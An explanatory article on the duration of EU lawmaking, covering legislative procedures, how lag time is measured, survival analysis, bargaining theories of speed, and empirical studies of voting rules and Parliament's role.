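# How long the European Union and other international organizations take to decide: the quantitative research and what it implies for AI

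## How the EU and other international organizations decide, and how the time is measured

The European Union (EU) is a union of 27 states that pass binding laws together. Since the 1980s, political scientists have measured how long the EU and other international organizations take to move from proposal to adoption, and have tried to explain why some decisions take weeks and others take years. Most of this research covers the EU, partly because public databases give the date of each EU proposal, vote and signature. Understanding the results requires knowing who decides in the EU, under which rules, and how researchers measure the time.

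### From proposal to signature

Three institutions make most EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has an almost exclusive right to propose it. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which has a minister from each member state, amend and adopt its proposals.

The directive on platform work, which concerns people who find jobs through apps, such as couriers, took almost three years from proposal to signature. The Commission proposed it in December 2021. A committee of the Parliament then worked on amendments. In the Council, national officials went through the text in a working group before it went to the member states' ambassadors and then to ministers. Each side needed more than a year to settle its negotiating position. Negotiators from Parliament, Council and Commission then met in trilogues, informal meetings to settle the text of a law. They struck a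 deal in December 2023, but too few governments backed it. More trilogues led to a second deal on 8 February 2024, which the ambassadors accepted on 11 March. Parliament approved the text in April, and the Council approved it in October, after lawyers and translators had finished their work. Representatives of the two institutions signed it on 23 October 2024.

Formally, all of that was a single "reading". If Parliament and Council can't agree in the first, they go through the text a second time, and if that fails too, a conciliation committee drafts a joint text for a third reading. In a shortcut called the "early second reading", the negotiators reach a deal after Parliament has voted its first-reading position, the Council adopts the deal as its own position, and Parliament then approves it unchanged. In the 1999–2004 parliamentary term, 28 percent of laws under this procedure passed at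 first reading. The share was 89 percent in 2014–2019 and 86 percent in 2019–2024, and third readings had disappeared, according to *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025) by the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), the Parliament's in-house research department.

The platform-work directive followed co-decision, officially called the ordinary legislative procedure since 2009, under which Parliament and the Council must agree on the same text. Under the older consultation procedure, still used in a few areas, the Council decides and Parliament only gives an opinion. In some emergencies the Council can act without Parliament. The former cooperation procedure gave Parliament a second reading and made its amendments hard for the Council to overturn, but gave it no final veto.

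The main distinction in Council voting is between unanimity and qualified majority voting (QMV). Under unanimity, any government can block a law by voting against it, but not by abstaining. QMV lets a large majority adopt a law over the opposition of the rest. For most of the EU's history, votes under QMV were weighted by country. In the early decades Germany had ten votes and Luxembourg two, and a law needed roughly five-sevenths of the total. Today a law needs the support of 55 percent of the member states (15 of 27), together representing 65 percent of the EU's population, and at least four states must oppose it to block it. *Essays on legislative decision-making in the European Union* (Pourebrahimi Andouhjerdi, 2025) covers 1,154 Council decisions from 2010 to 2021, of which 91 percent fell under QMV and a nearly identical share under co-decision.

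The Commission bases each proposal on an article of the EU's treaties, and that article fixes both the voting rule and Parliament's role. Laws under unanimity therefore differ from laws under QMV in subject as well as in rule, which makes their speed harder to compare. Even when a majority would be enough, ministers often keep talking until nobody objects. The debate over voting rules is largely about whether the mere possibility of a vote, which Golub's *In the Shadow of the Vote* (1999) calls its shadow, makes governments settle sooner.

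EU laws come in three binding types. A regulation applies directly in every member state. A directive sets an aim and leaves each state to write its own law to reach it. A decision binds only those it addresses, such as one state or one company. In Pourebrahimi Andouhjerdi's data, directives took 759 days on average, regulations 555 and decisions 351. The gap between directives and decisions is wider still in Ovádek (2026), *Legislative Output of the European Union*, which uses a much larger collection that reaches back to the EU's predecessors and includes a lot of routine business. Ovádek estimated that directives take about 596 days longer than decisions, and regulations only 27 days longer. His model explained less than 1 percent of the variation in time when it contained only the number of member states, and a third of it once he added the type of act. A study that mixes the types can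 therefore find a change in speed when only the mix has changed. Golub left regulations out for a related reason, that many of them are yearly bundles of farm prices and customs quotas.

The Council presidency and the European Council also influence the pace. The presidency chairs most Council meetings and decides which files get meeting time. It passes to another member state every six months, and Ireland has held it since July 2026. The European Council is separate from the Council and is the summit of national leaders. It doesn't legislate, but it sets priorities and can urge ministers and Parliament to hurry with a particular law.

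Governments have changed these rules in five treaties, and much of the research compares the years before and after them:

- **Single European Act (1987):** extended QMV, above all for laws on the common market, and created the cooperation procedure.
- **Maastricht Treaty (1993):** created co-decision, with a conciliation committee and a right for Parliament to reject a law for good.
- **Amsterdam Treaty (1999):** widened the use of co-decision and allowed Parliament and Council to finish a law at first reading.
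- **Nice Treaty (2003):** reweighted the votes in the Council before ten new members joined in 2004.
- **Lisbon Treaty (2009):** made co-decision the ordinary procedure, turned the European Council into a formal institution with a permanent president, and replaced weighted votes with today's double majority, in use since 2014.

Most other international organizations decide without an elected parliament, and their voting rules vary. NATO and the World Trade Organization work by consensus, which means a decision passes if no member objects. A United Nations Security Council resolution needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. The International Monetary Fund weights votes by each country's financial share, and its largest decisions need 85 percent of the votes, which gives the United States a veto. Few of these bodies start from a dated, public proposal like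 the Commission's, so researchers have to time them from another starting point, such as the outbreak of a war or a government's request for a loan.

### When the clock starts and stops

For EU laws, duration (or lag time) is the number of days between the formal proposal and adoption. The start is nearly always the day the Commission adopts its proposal, but the end varies slightly between studies. Golub stopped at adoption, while Pourebrahimi Andouhjerdi stopped at signature by Parliament and Council, which excludes laws that Parliament doesn't sign. Bressanelli, Koop and Reh, in *In the shadow of the European Council*, also count to signature, but in months. Adoption and signature are usually close together. The political deal can come much earlier. For example, the ambassadors accepted the platform-work text seven months before it was signed.

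None of these measures includes the time before the proposal, when the Commission consults, drafts and sometimes waits. *The policy priorities of the von der Leyen II Commission* (Sheil, 2026) reports that the public procurement reform, planned for the second quarter of 2026, slipped to September. In March 2026 the Commission also put off a proposal to end Russian oil imports because fuel prices had jumped. The measures also leave out the time after adoption. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the platform-work directive into national law, five years after the proposal, but the measured duration covers less than three of those years.

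Some proposals never become law. Of the 1,262 directives the Commission proposed in 1974–95, the Council had adopted 1,006 by the end of 1996; 135 were pending and the Commission had withdrawn 121. Bressanelli and colleagues left out 260 withdrawn or rejected proposals because these never reached an agreement to time. That is defensible, but if the Commission tends to withdraw proposals because they are stuck, leaving them out makes the process look quicker than it is. When Bressanelli and colleagues included them as proposals that never passed, their main results hardly changed.

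### Forward lag and backward lag

The time a group of laws took to adopt depends on how the laws are grouped, and Golub introduced the terms "forward lag" and "backward lag" for two ways of doing this. Forward lag groups laws by year of proposal and measures, for example, how long the proposals of 1975 took. Backward lag groups them by year of adoption and measures, for example, how long the laws that the Council adopted in 1986 had been pending.

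Suppose the Commission makes three proposals in 2010. The Council adopts two of them after one year and the third after six, in 2016. In 2015 the Commission makes a fourth, which the Council also adopts in 2016, after one year. The average forward lag is 2.7 years for the proposals made in 2010 and one year for the proposal made in 2015. The average backward lag for the proposals adopted in 2016 is 3.5 years, because the Council adopted an old proposal that year as well as a new one. A jump in backward lag can therefore mean that a blockage has ended, while a jump in forward lag means that new proposals are being delayed.

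Forward lag has its own weakness. It makes the most recent years look fast when a dataset contains only finished laws. If the data end in 2021, for example, a proposal from 2020 appears only if it passed in less than two years. Pourebrahimi Andouhjerdi avoided this by sorting laws by year of signature, and saw no clear trend between 2010 and 2021. However, the results are then backward lags, and they leave out proposals still pending at the end of 2021.

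### Pending proposals, hazards and hazard ratios

Survival analysis, also called event history analysis, includes pending cases in the calculation. Medical researchers use it to study how long patients live after a treatment when some are still alive at the end of the study. In the study of laws, a proposal "survives" as long as it is pending, and the event is its adoption. Five invented proposals illustrate the method.

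| Proposal | Voting rule | Months observed | Status at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | QMV | 9 | adopted |
| B | QMV | 12 | adopted |
| C | QMV | 24 | pending |
| D | unanimity | 15 | adopted |
| E | unanimity | 30 | pending |

Proposals C and E are censored, which means we know only that they lasted at least 24 and 30 months. Dropping them gives an average of 12 months for A, B and D. Treating them as if they passed on the last day of observation gives an average of 18 months, which is still too low because both will take longer. Golub turned to event history analysis because ordinary regression forces a researcher to make one of these two mistakes. The median is known to be 15 months despite the censoring, because the third proposal to pass did so in month 15 and C and E had already lasted longer than that.

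The hazard is the chance that a proposal still pending will pass in the next period. In month 9, one of the five pending proposals passed, so the hazard was one in five. It was one in four in month 12 and one in three in month 15. C and E count as pending for as long as anyone observed them, so the calculation still uses what is known about them. In a real study, Bressanelli and colleagues split 2,139 laws and pending proposals into 46,113 monthly observations and marked the month in which each law passed. Dividing the number of laws passed by the number of monthly observations gives a rough average hazard of 4.5 percent a month.

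To compare the two voting rules in the example, add up the months. The three proposals under QMV were pending for 45 months in all and two of them passed, a hazard of about 4.4 percent a month. The two under unanimity were also pending for 45 months and one passed, about 2.2 percent. The hazard ratio is 2: in any month, a pending proposal under QMV was twice as likely to pass. (With five cases this could easily be chance.)

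A hazard ratio of 2 means that QMV halves the average time only if the hazard stays constant, and for laws it doesn't. Hardly any proposals can pass in the first months, while committees and working groups are still reading them. Suppose that no proposal can pass in its first 12 months, and that 10 percent of the pending proposals then pass each month under unanimity and 20 percent under QMV. The hazard ratio is again 2, but the average time is 22 months (12 plus 10) under unanimity and 17 months (12 plus 5) under QMV, so QMV saves less than a quarter of the time. Where the hazard falls over time, because the remaining proposals are the deadlocked ones, a ratio of 2 can cut the average by more than half. Golub expected the chance of adoption to rise, peak and then decline, and chose the log-logistic model, which has that shape.

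If the hazard ratio is constant, the share of proposals still pending in the faster group equals the share in the slower group raised to the power of the ratio. If 60 percent of ordinary proposals are pending after 18 months and the hazard ratio is 2, then 36 percent of the faster group (0.6 × 0.6) are still pending at that point.

### How long an EU law takes on average

Bressanelli and colleagues found that co-decision laws took an average of 639 days, or 21 months, in data covering July 1999 to August 2024. Pourebrahimi Andouhjerdi found an average of 586 days, about 19 months, for 968 proposals on which the Council decided between 2010 and 2021. For the 2019–2024 parliamentary term, EPRS reports averages of 17 months for laws passed at first reading and 39 months for those passed at second reading. Because 86 percent of the laws passed at first reading, the combined average for the term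 was 20 months, close to the two academic averages.

The remaining differences come from which laws and years each study counts. Bressanelli and colleagues excluded laws that merely codify, repeal or technically adapt older ones, since these pass quickly, and this raises their average. Their period is also twice as long. Urgent files lower the average, so it depends partly on how many emergencies a period contained. In the 2019–2024 term, which included the pandemic and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Parliament handled an unusual number of proposals under its urgent procedure, and these took 1.7 months on average. Without them, the average for the term rises from 20 months to 24.

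These figures are all means, and a few very slow laws raise them. A tenth of the adopted laws in Bressanelli and colleagues' data took more than three years. The directive on women on company boards took about ten years.

Pourebrahimi Andouhjerdi found 502 days for laws that passed at first reading and 1,055 for those that passed at second. This doesn't show that a second reading adds a year and a half, because laws go to a second reading when they are contested or when something has interrupted them. In the 2019–2024 term, nearly all the second-reading laws were part of the EU's seven-year budget. The Commission had proposed them in 2018, and an election, a new Commission and the start of the pandemic then delayed them.

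The averages also depend on when they are calculated. Half a year before that term ended, EPRS (2024) reported averages of 15 and 37 months. The final averages were 17 and 39 months, because Parliament and the Council used the last months before the 2024 election to finish old files, including asylum laws that the Commission had first proposed in 2016.

For the present term, the official monitoring tracks how many laws are adopted, not how long they take. Sheil reports that the number of adopted legislative proposals rose from 57 to 105 in the six months to August 2026. In April 2026 the three institutions signed a roadmap with target dates for finishing negotiations on priority files, and they plan to review progress every quarter. An average duration calculated now would be hard to interpret. The current Commission took office in December 2024, so none of its own proposals could have taken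 more than 21 months by the end of August. But 159 of the 423 initiatives on its list came from earlier Commissions, and some of those had been waiting for years.

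## What theories of bargaining predict about speed

Political scientists have four accounts of bargaining that could explain why some laws take much longer than others. In spatial models, speed depends on how much room the governments' positions leave for a deal. In coalition counts, it depends on how many combinations of governments could pass one. The third account is about the work of finding a deal, and the fourth is about what negotiators lose by waiting.

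### Room for a deal: winset and core

Spatial models place each government's preferred outcome, its "ideal point", on a line or a map and assume that the government prefers outcomes closer to that point. Suppose five governments have ideal points at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the existing policy, the status quo, is at 0. The government at 1 prefers anything between 0 and 2 to the status quo, because everything in that range is closer to 1 than 0 is. The government at 2 prefers anything between 0 and 4, the government at 3 anything between 0 and 6, and so on.

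The winset is the set of outcomes that enough governments prefer to the status quo. Under unanimity it runs from 0 to 2, because the government at 1 has to agree. If four of the five governments are enough, the others don't need that government's agreement, and the winset runs from 0 to 4. If three are enough, it runs from 0 to 6.

The core is the set of policies that, once in force, no coalition large enough to change them would want to replace. Under unanimity it runs from 1 to 5, because moving away from any policy in that range would make at least one government worse off. If four of the five governments must agree, the core shrinks to the range from 2 to 4, and if three must agree, it shrinks to the single point 3. If the status quo is inside the core, the winset is empty and the policy cannot change.

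The core depends only on the ideal points and the voting rule, while the winset also depends on the status quo. If the status quo moves from 0 to 1.5, the four-of-five winset shrinks to between 1.5 and 2.5, but the core still runs from 2 to 4.

None of this refers to time. Schulz and König, in *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union*, explicitly assumed that decisions take longer the wider the core is. They reasoned that real negotiators don't give up where the model shows gridlock. Instead, negotiators offer a government whose vote they need a side payment or a concession on some other law, and that bargaining takes time. Governments that broadly agree can skip this bargaining.

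The same assumption also predicts how Parliament affects speed. Suppose four of five governments must agree and Parliament's ideal point is at 6. Under co-decision the core runs from 2 to 6, because Parliament would block any move to a lower number from a policy between 4 and 6. Under the old cooperation procedure it runs only from 2 to 5, because a unanimous Council could override Parliament. A Parliament at 3 would not change the core under either procedure. Schulz and König expected Parliament to slow decisions because it had consistently wanted more European integration than any government.

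### Counting coalitions

One argument is that the smaller the share of possible coalitions that can win a vote, the longer it takes to form a winning one. This share depends on the voting rule and ignores members' positions. Five equal members can form 32 coalitions, including the empty one and the one with all five members. Of these, 16 win under simple majority, 6 under a four-fifths rule, and 1 under unanimity.

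The share of possible coalitions that can win also falls as members join, even if the required percentage of votes stays the same. If eight of ten equal members must agree, 56 of 1,024 coalitions win, or about 5 percent, compared with 19 percent if four of five must agree. According to Golub, the share in the Council fell from nearly 22 percent before 1973 to under 10 percent after Spain and Portugal joined in 1986. He therefore expected enlargement to slow decisions under both majority voting and unanimity. A weakness of the method is that it gives every coalition the same weight, including those no minister would consider.

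### The work of negotiating and the cost of waiting

In the transaction-cost account, bargaining takes time because governments don't know exactly what the others would accept. Somebody has to sound them out, draft a compromise and check that it is still acceptable after each change. Häge argues in *The Efficiency of Legislative Decision-Making in the Council of the EU* that this takes longer the more actors have to approve. The number of possible bilateral conversations grows much faster than the membership, from 15 among six governments to 351 among 27. Hertz and Leuffen (2011) predicted in *Too Big to Run?* that each round of EU enlargement would therefore slow lawmaking.

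The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made an older version of this argument, which Drüner (2007) summarizes in *Between Chaos and Sclerosis*. Requiring more members to agree protects each of them from harmful decisions but also increases the time and effort needed to decide, which rise steeply as the rule approaches unanimity. Under unanimity the last government to agree can demand concessions because nobody can replace it, whereas under majority rule the others can look for a different partner.

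Impatience makes negotiators more willing to concede. Suppose a government can accept a deal worth 85 to it today or hold out for one worth 95 in the next round. If a round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 5 percent, the later deal is worth about 90 and the government waits. If delay reduces the value by 15 percent, the later deal is worth about 81 and the government signs now. A deadline, an expiring law or an angry public at home can increase the loss from delay. The account therefore predicts that the same governments, with the same positions and voting rule, will settle sooner when they lose more by waiting.

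### The shadow of the vote

Majority voting can change behavior even if nobody votes. Under unanimity, with the status quo at 0, the government at 1 can block any law above 2. If four votes are enough, the other governments can pass a law at 3 without its support, and it likes that law less than having no law. It then does better to offer its support early in return for a milder law, say at 2.5. If the others accept, the law passes by consensus. This is the mechanism behind Golub's "shadow of the vote".

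The EU's history offers a test of this idea. In 1966, after Charles de Gaulle insisted that no majority should override France's vital interests, the governments reached an informal understanding, the Luxembourg Compromise. On the usual account, every government had a veto from then on, whatever the treaty said. If so, proposals under qualified majority voting (QMV) should have passed no faster than others until the Single European Act of 1987. Schulz and König accepted that account, but Golub suspected that the compromise had little lasting effect and predicted that QMV had been faster all along. He also allowed that a "veto culture" might have developed after 1992, with ministers again waiting for everyone to agree even though they could now vote on more proposals.

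### Häge's objection and his model

Häge objects that spatial models and coalition counts predict whether a decision is possible, but not how long it takes. In the basic spatial model, everyone knows everyone else's position, so governments adopt a change at once if a winning coalition prefers it to the status quo, and otherwise the proposal fails at once. Having many possible winning coalitions doesn't mean that one will form quickly.

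The assumption about side payments doesn't fix the argument, according to Häge's *The Duration of Multilateral Negotiations in the Council of the European Union*, because a theory of speed has to model package deals if they are what breaks a deadlock. It's also unclear why a package deal should take longer than a simple one. Governments could strike either immediately if they know each other's positions, and could need a long time for both if they don't. Schulz and König conceded part of this, since they knew of few dynamic models with testable predictions about duration and left the task to others. The objection is logically sound, but a narrow winset could still go together with slow talks for reasons outside the model.

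Häge's alternative is a computer simulation. He first built it to explain why the Council so often agrees without a vote, and published that version in *Coalition Building and Consensus in the Council of the European Union* (2012). Its premise is that governments want to belong to a group large enough to block a decision, because the others then have to take their views into account.

In the version for duration, each simulated negotiator starts at a random point on a two-dimensional map. With 27 members and a threshold of 72 percent, a law needs 20 votes and eight members can block it. In each round, every negotiator outside a blocking coalition looks at the nearest other coalition. If that coalition is at least as large as its own, it joins with a probability of

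max(V, min(I, S)).

I, S and V each run from 0 to 1. I is the negotiator's impatience, which the computer draws at random at the start. S is higher the closer the other coalition's position is to the negotiator's ideal point. It is just under 0.5 at a distance of 10 percent of the map and about 0.2 at 20 percent. V is the shadow of the vote, or the threat of being outvoted, which stays near zero until the existing coalitions come close to 20 members and then rises steeply. A negotiator therefore normally moves only if it is impatient and the other coalition is close, but a strong enough threat of being outvoted will make it move even if neither condition holds.

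One of Häge's runs shows the switch. After three rounds, the largest coalition had six members and V was 0.11. In the fourth round, two blocking coalitions formed, of nine and ten members, and a third group had three. Together they had 22 members, enough to pass a law, so V jumped to 1. A negotiator far from the nearest large coalition (S was 0.09) would almost never have joined it before, but now joined with certainty, and the talks ended in that round.

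Häge then ran the simulation 100 times for each combination of settings, with between six and 30 members. Impatience had a large effect on duration, which also rose almost in a straight line with the number of members. The increase with membership is almost automatic, because blocking takes two members out of six but eight out of 27, and a group of eight needs more steps to form. Spreading the ideal points further apart lengthened the talks only slightly, and dividing the negotiators into two opposed camps didn't lengthen them at all. In both cases most negotiators could still find partners with ideal points close to their own.

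The simulation's finding that opposed camps have no effect on speed deserves less weight than its other findings, because Häge assumed that blocking coalitions settle with each other immediately once they have formed. In practice that stage can take months, as it did for the platform-work directive. The simulation also excludes unanimity and cases in which a blocking minority prefers the status quo, which Häge considers exceptions because only about 10 percent of proposals fail. Its rounds don't correspond to any number of days, so it can rank influences on speed but can't predict how long a law will take.

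### Core against winset

Testing spatial models properly requires knowing each government's position on each proposal, and researchers have collected such data only for small sets of laws. In *The core or the winset?*, Drüner, Klüver and colleagues (2018) compared how well the core and the winset predict how long a decision takes and how much policy changes. The winset had a strong and systematic influence on both. The smaller it was, the longer the decision took and the less policy could change.

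Drüner's 2007 dissertation contains a similar analysis and estimates the size of the effect. It covers 62 Commission proposals for which experts had estimated the positions of the member states, the Commission and Parliament. In a survival model, a proposal whose winset covered the whole range of positions took 39 percent less time than one with an empty winset. With so few cases, the range of uncertainty is wide, roughly 10 to 60 percent. The size of the core had no detectable effect. Drüner argues that this is because the core leaves out the status quo, and negotiators care about how a proposal compares with what they already have.

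Two of his cases show both the appeal and the limits of the approach. A proposal on registering cattle and labeling beef had the largest possible winset and passed in 204 days. A directive on guarantees for consumer goods split the governments into two camps of similar strength on opposite sides of the status quo, so its winset was empty. It took 1,071 days. But by the logic of the model it shouldn't have passed at all, so something the model doesn't contain must have broken the deadlock. Package deals are the obvious candidate, yet Drüner found no difference in speed where conditions favored trading votes, that is, where a proposal had several contested issues and governments differed in how much they cared. (He could measure only the opportunity for trades and not the trades themselves.)

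### Where the predictions differ

| Change | Spatial models | Coalition counts | Transaction costs | Impatience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMV replaces unanimity | faster if positions differ | faster | faster | faster if governments fear being outvoted |
| More member states | depends on the newcomers' positions | slower | slower | no clear prediction |
| More power for Parliament | slower if it lies outside the Council's core | slower | slower | slower if publicity makes concessions harder |
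| Larger backlog | no prediction | no prediction | slower | faster if governments feel pressed |

All four accounts predict faster decisions under QMV, so finding that decisions are faster doesn't show which account is right. The estimates can also hide the voting rule's effect. In Drüner's analysis the rule had no significant effect of its own, probably because it had already helped to determine the size of the winset. Golub points out that if governments agree on a subject, laws on it could pass even faster under unanimity than laws on other subjects do under QMV.

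The theories' predictions differ more clearly on enlargement. If five governments at 3 join the original five and a decision requires eight votes out of ten, the share of winning coalitions drops from 19 to 5 percent and there are more governments to consult. Coalition counts and transaction costs therefore both predict slower decisions. But the core shrinks from the range between 2 and 4 to the single point 3, which on Schulz and König's assumption means faster decisions. Empirically, Hertz and Leuffen found that a larger membership slowed lawmaking, while Golub (2007) found that enlargement had sped it up, contrary to his own earlier prediction.

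On Parliament's role, the accounts disagree mainly about whether its position matters. In a spatial model, Parliament adds no delay if it wants roughly what the governments want. In the transaction-cost account, it adds delay regardless, because it is one more actor to satisfy. Drüner's results favor the transaction-cost account here. His winset already included Parliament's position under co-decision, and co-decision still took 114 percent longer than consultation. Häge adds an explanation based on impatience, in which Parliament's involvement brings public attention and ministers under public scrutiny are slower to make concessions.

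A backlog of proposals could slow decisions down or speed them up. Ministers and officials have limited time, so a new proposal may wait behind the old ones. But a growing backlog may also push the Council to deal with new proposals faster, an effect that earlier researchers had called "policy pressure". Golub included the backlog in his 1999 study as the "waiting room" hypothesis but did not predict whether it would slow decisions or speed them up.

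## Statistical models of the EU's legislative record: voting rules and the Parliament

Political scientists have tested these predictions on thousands of EU proposals. They agree that laws take longer when Parliament can do more than give an opinion, but disagree about the effect of qualified majority voting (QMV). In a study of proposals from 1984 to 1994, those under unanimity took 4.8 times as long as those under QMV. In another study, which covers a longer period that includes those years, proposals under unanimity took only 1.15 times as long from 1979 on. Both studies used the same type of survival model, so the difference probably comes from which laws the researchers counted.

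### The first counts

Examples alone can't show whether the Single European Act of 1987 made the Council faster, because they can be found for either side. The usual view around 1990 was that the Council had hardly functioned before the act and had worked fast ever since, and people mostly argued this from examples. Claus-Dieter Ehlermann, who had served in the Commission, contrasted 16 slow directives from before the act with 12 fast ones from after it. In financial services and the recognition of diplomas, his older directives took 74 to 121 months and his newer ones 20 to 27. Golub searched the same fields and found seven older directives that had taken 4 to 14 months and four newer proposals that had taken 34 to 53.

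Ehlermann had earlier worked with Samuel Krislov and Joseph Weiler (1986) on a larger count, which covered 472 decisions from 1958 to 1981. It showed no increase in the time from proposal to decision. But according to Golub, 37 percent of the cases had no proposal date, and only seven of the Commission's 23 departments had supplied data. The three also argued that the possibility of a vote had mattered, but they did not compare proposals under QMV with proposals under unanimity.

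Thomas Sloot and Piet Verschuren (1990) did make that comparison, in an ordinary regression on proposals from five years between 1975 and 1986, and found that the voting rule made no difference. But they counted only proposals that had passed by October 1988. Suppose every proposal under QMV takes one year, while under unanimity half take one year and half take four. A researcher who counts only the proposals that pass within three years will see only one-year proposals under both rules, and will wrongly conclude that the rule makes no difference. Schulz and König suspected that leaving out pending proposals had hidden the effect in this way.

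### Golub's directives

Golub's 1999 model covers 1,141 of the 1,262 directives that the Commission proposed in 1974–95, which is the number left after subtracting the 121 that the Commission withdrew. The model includes the voting rule, Parliament's role, enlargement, the backlog and new policy fields, and it allows the effect of qualified majority voting to change in 1979, 1987 and 1993.

Between 1974 and 1979, when governments supposedly ignored the treaty's voting rules because of the Luxembourg Compromise, proposals under QMV took 74 percent less time than proposals under unanimity. After 1979 the advantage shrank to 13 percent. Golub attributes the change to Margaret Thatcher, who became British prime minister that year and threatened to obstruct decisions until the other governments reduced Britain's budget payments. After she arrived, proposals under unanimity took 38 percent longer,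 while proposals under QMV took more than four times as long.

Golub calls the remaining 13 percent significant, but his table doesn't support that. The figure comes from adding the coefficients for QMV (−1.36) and QMV after 1979 (+1.22), which gives −0.14. Their standard errors are 0.21 and 0.33, so the standard error of the sum is at least about 0.12, regardless of how the two estimates are correlated. An effect has to be roughly twice its standard error to be statistically significant, and −0.14 falls short of that. His data are therefore compatible with QMV having no effect on speed after 1979.

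The results for Parliament are firmer. Compared with consultation, the cooperation procedure, which gave Parliament a second reading, lengthened decision-making by 147 percent, and co-decision lengthened it by 174 percent. Both estimates are several times their standard errors and hardly change across the three versions of the model. However, the co-decision estimate is based on the procedure's first three years, when Parliament and the Council were still learning to use it.

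Golub also found that laws under QMV took 91 percent longer after the Maastricht Treaty, which he read as a sign of the "veto culture" he had suspected. The estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, a weak standard, and in only one of the three versions. In 2007 he and a co-author concluded that any norm of unanimity was weaker than he had thought.

### The log-logistic model step by step

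In Golub's model, the natural logarithm of a proposal's duration in days is a sum of effects. The constant is 7.25, qualified majority voting (QMV) contributes −1.36, and each proposal in the backlog contributes −0.007. For a proposal from before 1979 with an illustrative backlog of 150, the sum under unanimity is 7.25 − 0.007 × 150 = 6.20, which gives a median duration of e^6.20, or 493 days. Under QMV the sum is 6.20 − 1.36 = 4.84, which gives a median of 126 days, a 74 percent reduction.

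Another number, the scale, describes how widely durations spread around the median. Golub estimated it at 0.597. The share of proposals adopted by day *t* is

1 / (1 + (median / *t*)^(1 / scale)),

and 1 / 0.597 is 1.675. For day 180 under unanimity, 493 / 180 is 2.74, and 2.74 to the power 1.675 is 5.4, so the share is 1 / 6.4, or 16 percent. Under QMV the same calculation gives 64 percent.

| Days since proposal | Adopted under unanimity | Adopted under QMV | Hazard ratio |
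|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1% | 8% | 9.0 |
| 180 | 16% | 64% | 4.1 |
| 365 | 38% | 86% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 77% | 97% | 1.3 |

In a log-logistic model, the hazard ratio between QMV and unanimity equals the ratio of the shares of proposals adopted so far under each rule, so it starts high and falls toward 1. QMV divides the duration by the same factor for every proposal, but its relative advantage in the chance that a pending proposal is adopted in the next month shrinks over time. That chance peaks around day 100 under QMV and around day 390 under unanimity, then declines.

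After 1979 the medians in this example become 678 days under unanimity and 589 under QMV. The cooperation procedure raises the QMV median to about 1,450 days, and co-decision raises it to about 1,620. These figures keep the backlog at 150 and ignore the coefficients that Golub couldn't distinguish from zero. He concluded that reform had slowed the EU down, because governments usually gave Parliament more power over a subject when they moved it from unanimity to QMV, and in his estimates Parliament's involvement added far more time than QMV saved.

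### All binding laws instead of directives

Schulz and König criticized Golub for studying only directives, which made up less than a fifth of the EU's legislative output. They followed all 5,183 proposals for regulations, directives and decisions from 1984 to 1994 through the end of 1995, by which time the Council had adopted 3,708. They also used a log-logistic model, with controls for the type of law, four policy areas and the year of the proposal.

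| Compared with | Change | Effect on duration |
|---|---|---|
| QMV | unanimity | +383% |
| Parliament without a formal role | cooperation or co-decision | +286% |
| regulation or decision | directive | +81% |
| internal market | outside the four policy areas | +195% |
| trade | outside the four policy areas | +73% |

In this model, QMV saves more time than Parliament's involvement adds, the opposite of what Golub found for the period after 1979. Schulz and König therefore regarded the extension of QMV in 1987 as an effective response to the EU's growing workload. They saw the delay from Parliament as something governments had knowingly accepted in exchange for more democracy.

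The set of laws is very different from Golub's. Agriculture and trade account for more than two-thirds of the proposals, and the median time was 156 days. Four-fifths of the proposals fell under QMV, including the yearly farm prices and customs quotas that Golub had deliberately left out. Schulz and König did control for the policy area and the type of law, but these controls don't separate a routine quota from a fundamental reform of farm policy when both are agricultural regulations under QMV. If routine business falls mostly under QMV, some of the speed attributed to the voting rule is due to the proposals being routine. The factor of 4.8 is a fair description of how the two groups differed, but it's a poor guide to how much faster a contested law would pass if governments switched it from unanimity to QMV.

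Parliament had a formal role in only 7 percent of the proposals, too few for Schulz and König to analyze the cooperation and co-decision procedures separately. The chance of adopting these proposals peaked twice over time rather than once. They thought this might reflect the second-reading deadlines, which totaled nine months under cooperation and fourteen under co-decision. The first reading had no deadline under any procedure.

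### Measuring the governments' disagreement

Neither study measured what the governments wanted. König (2007), in *Divergence or convergence?*, tried to do so for proposals from 1984 to the end of the 1990s, and his models included 9,131 of them. He scored each national party's election manifesto on several policy dimensions, averaged the scores of the parties in each government, and used the distance between the two most extreme governments as the level of conflict. He used separate scores for agriculture, trade, the internal market, and common rules on competition and tax, and used attitudes to European integration for everything else.

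Laws took longer when governments were further apart on agriculture, trade or the internal market. Qualified majority voting sped laws up, and Parliament's involvement slowed them down by less. König also tested an idea from constructivism, which emphasizes how shared norms shape what governments want. If years of meetings in Brussels had taught governments to think alike, the distances between them should have shrunk or stopped affecting how long laws took in these central policy areas, but König found that neither had happened.

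Party manifestos are a rough source for positions on EU proposals. The score for the internal market, for example, counts favorable mentions of free enterprise, human rights and decentralization, which are a poor guide to a government's view of a directive on toy safety. König's table is also hard to interpret. If the coefficients described the logarithm of days, the constant of 7.25 would make sense, but the positive coefficient for QMV would mean that QMV slows laws down. König reads the coefficients as effects on the chance of adoption, which fits his plots. He is probably right about the direction of the effects, but the table doesn't give a usable estimate of their size.

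### Rules that change while a proposal is pending

Golub (2007), in *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making*, argued that methodological problems made the conclusions of all four earlier survival studies unreliable. Two of the four seem to have been his own, from 1999 and 2002. He fitted a new model to 1,669 directives from 1968 to 1998 and again found that qualified majority voting speeds up important laws, while more power for Parliament and extreme differences between governments slow them down.

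One of the problems was that treaty reforms can change the voting rule for a pending proposal. Golub had already raised this objection in 1999 against an early version of Schulz and König's study. For example, a proposal that the Commission made under unanimity in January 1985 could move to QMV with the Single European Act in July 1987, and the Council could adopt it that December. A model with one voting rule per proposal either counts this adoption under unanimity or counts the two and a half years before the reform as time under QMV. Both mistakes tend to make QMV look less effective than it was, so they are unlikely to explain why the estimate of 4.8 is so high.

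In 1999 Golub avoided the problem by stopping the clock at each reform. The proposal in the example would count as still pending after 30 months, and its adoption would drop out of the analysis. This is simple, but it discards the old proposals that passed after the rule changed. The better solution is a time-varying covariate, a factor whose value can change while a proposal is pending. The researcher splits the proposal into two records, one for the 30 months pending under unanimity and one for the five months under QMV that end in adoption. The public dataset from the later work, which RDocumentation's *GolubEUPData* describes, has 3,001 observations. That is far more than the number of directives, which is consistent with such splitting.

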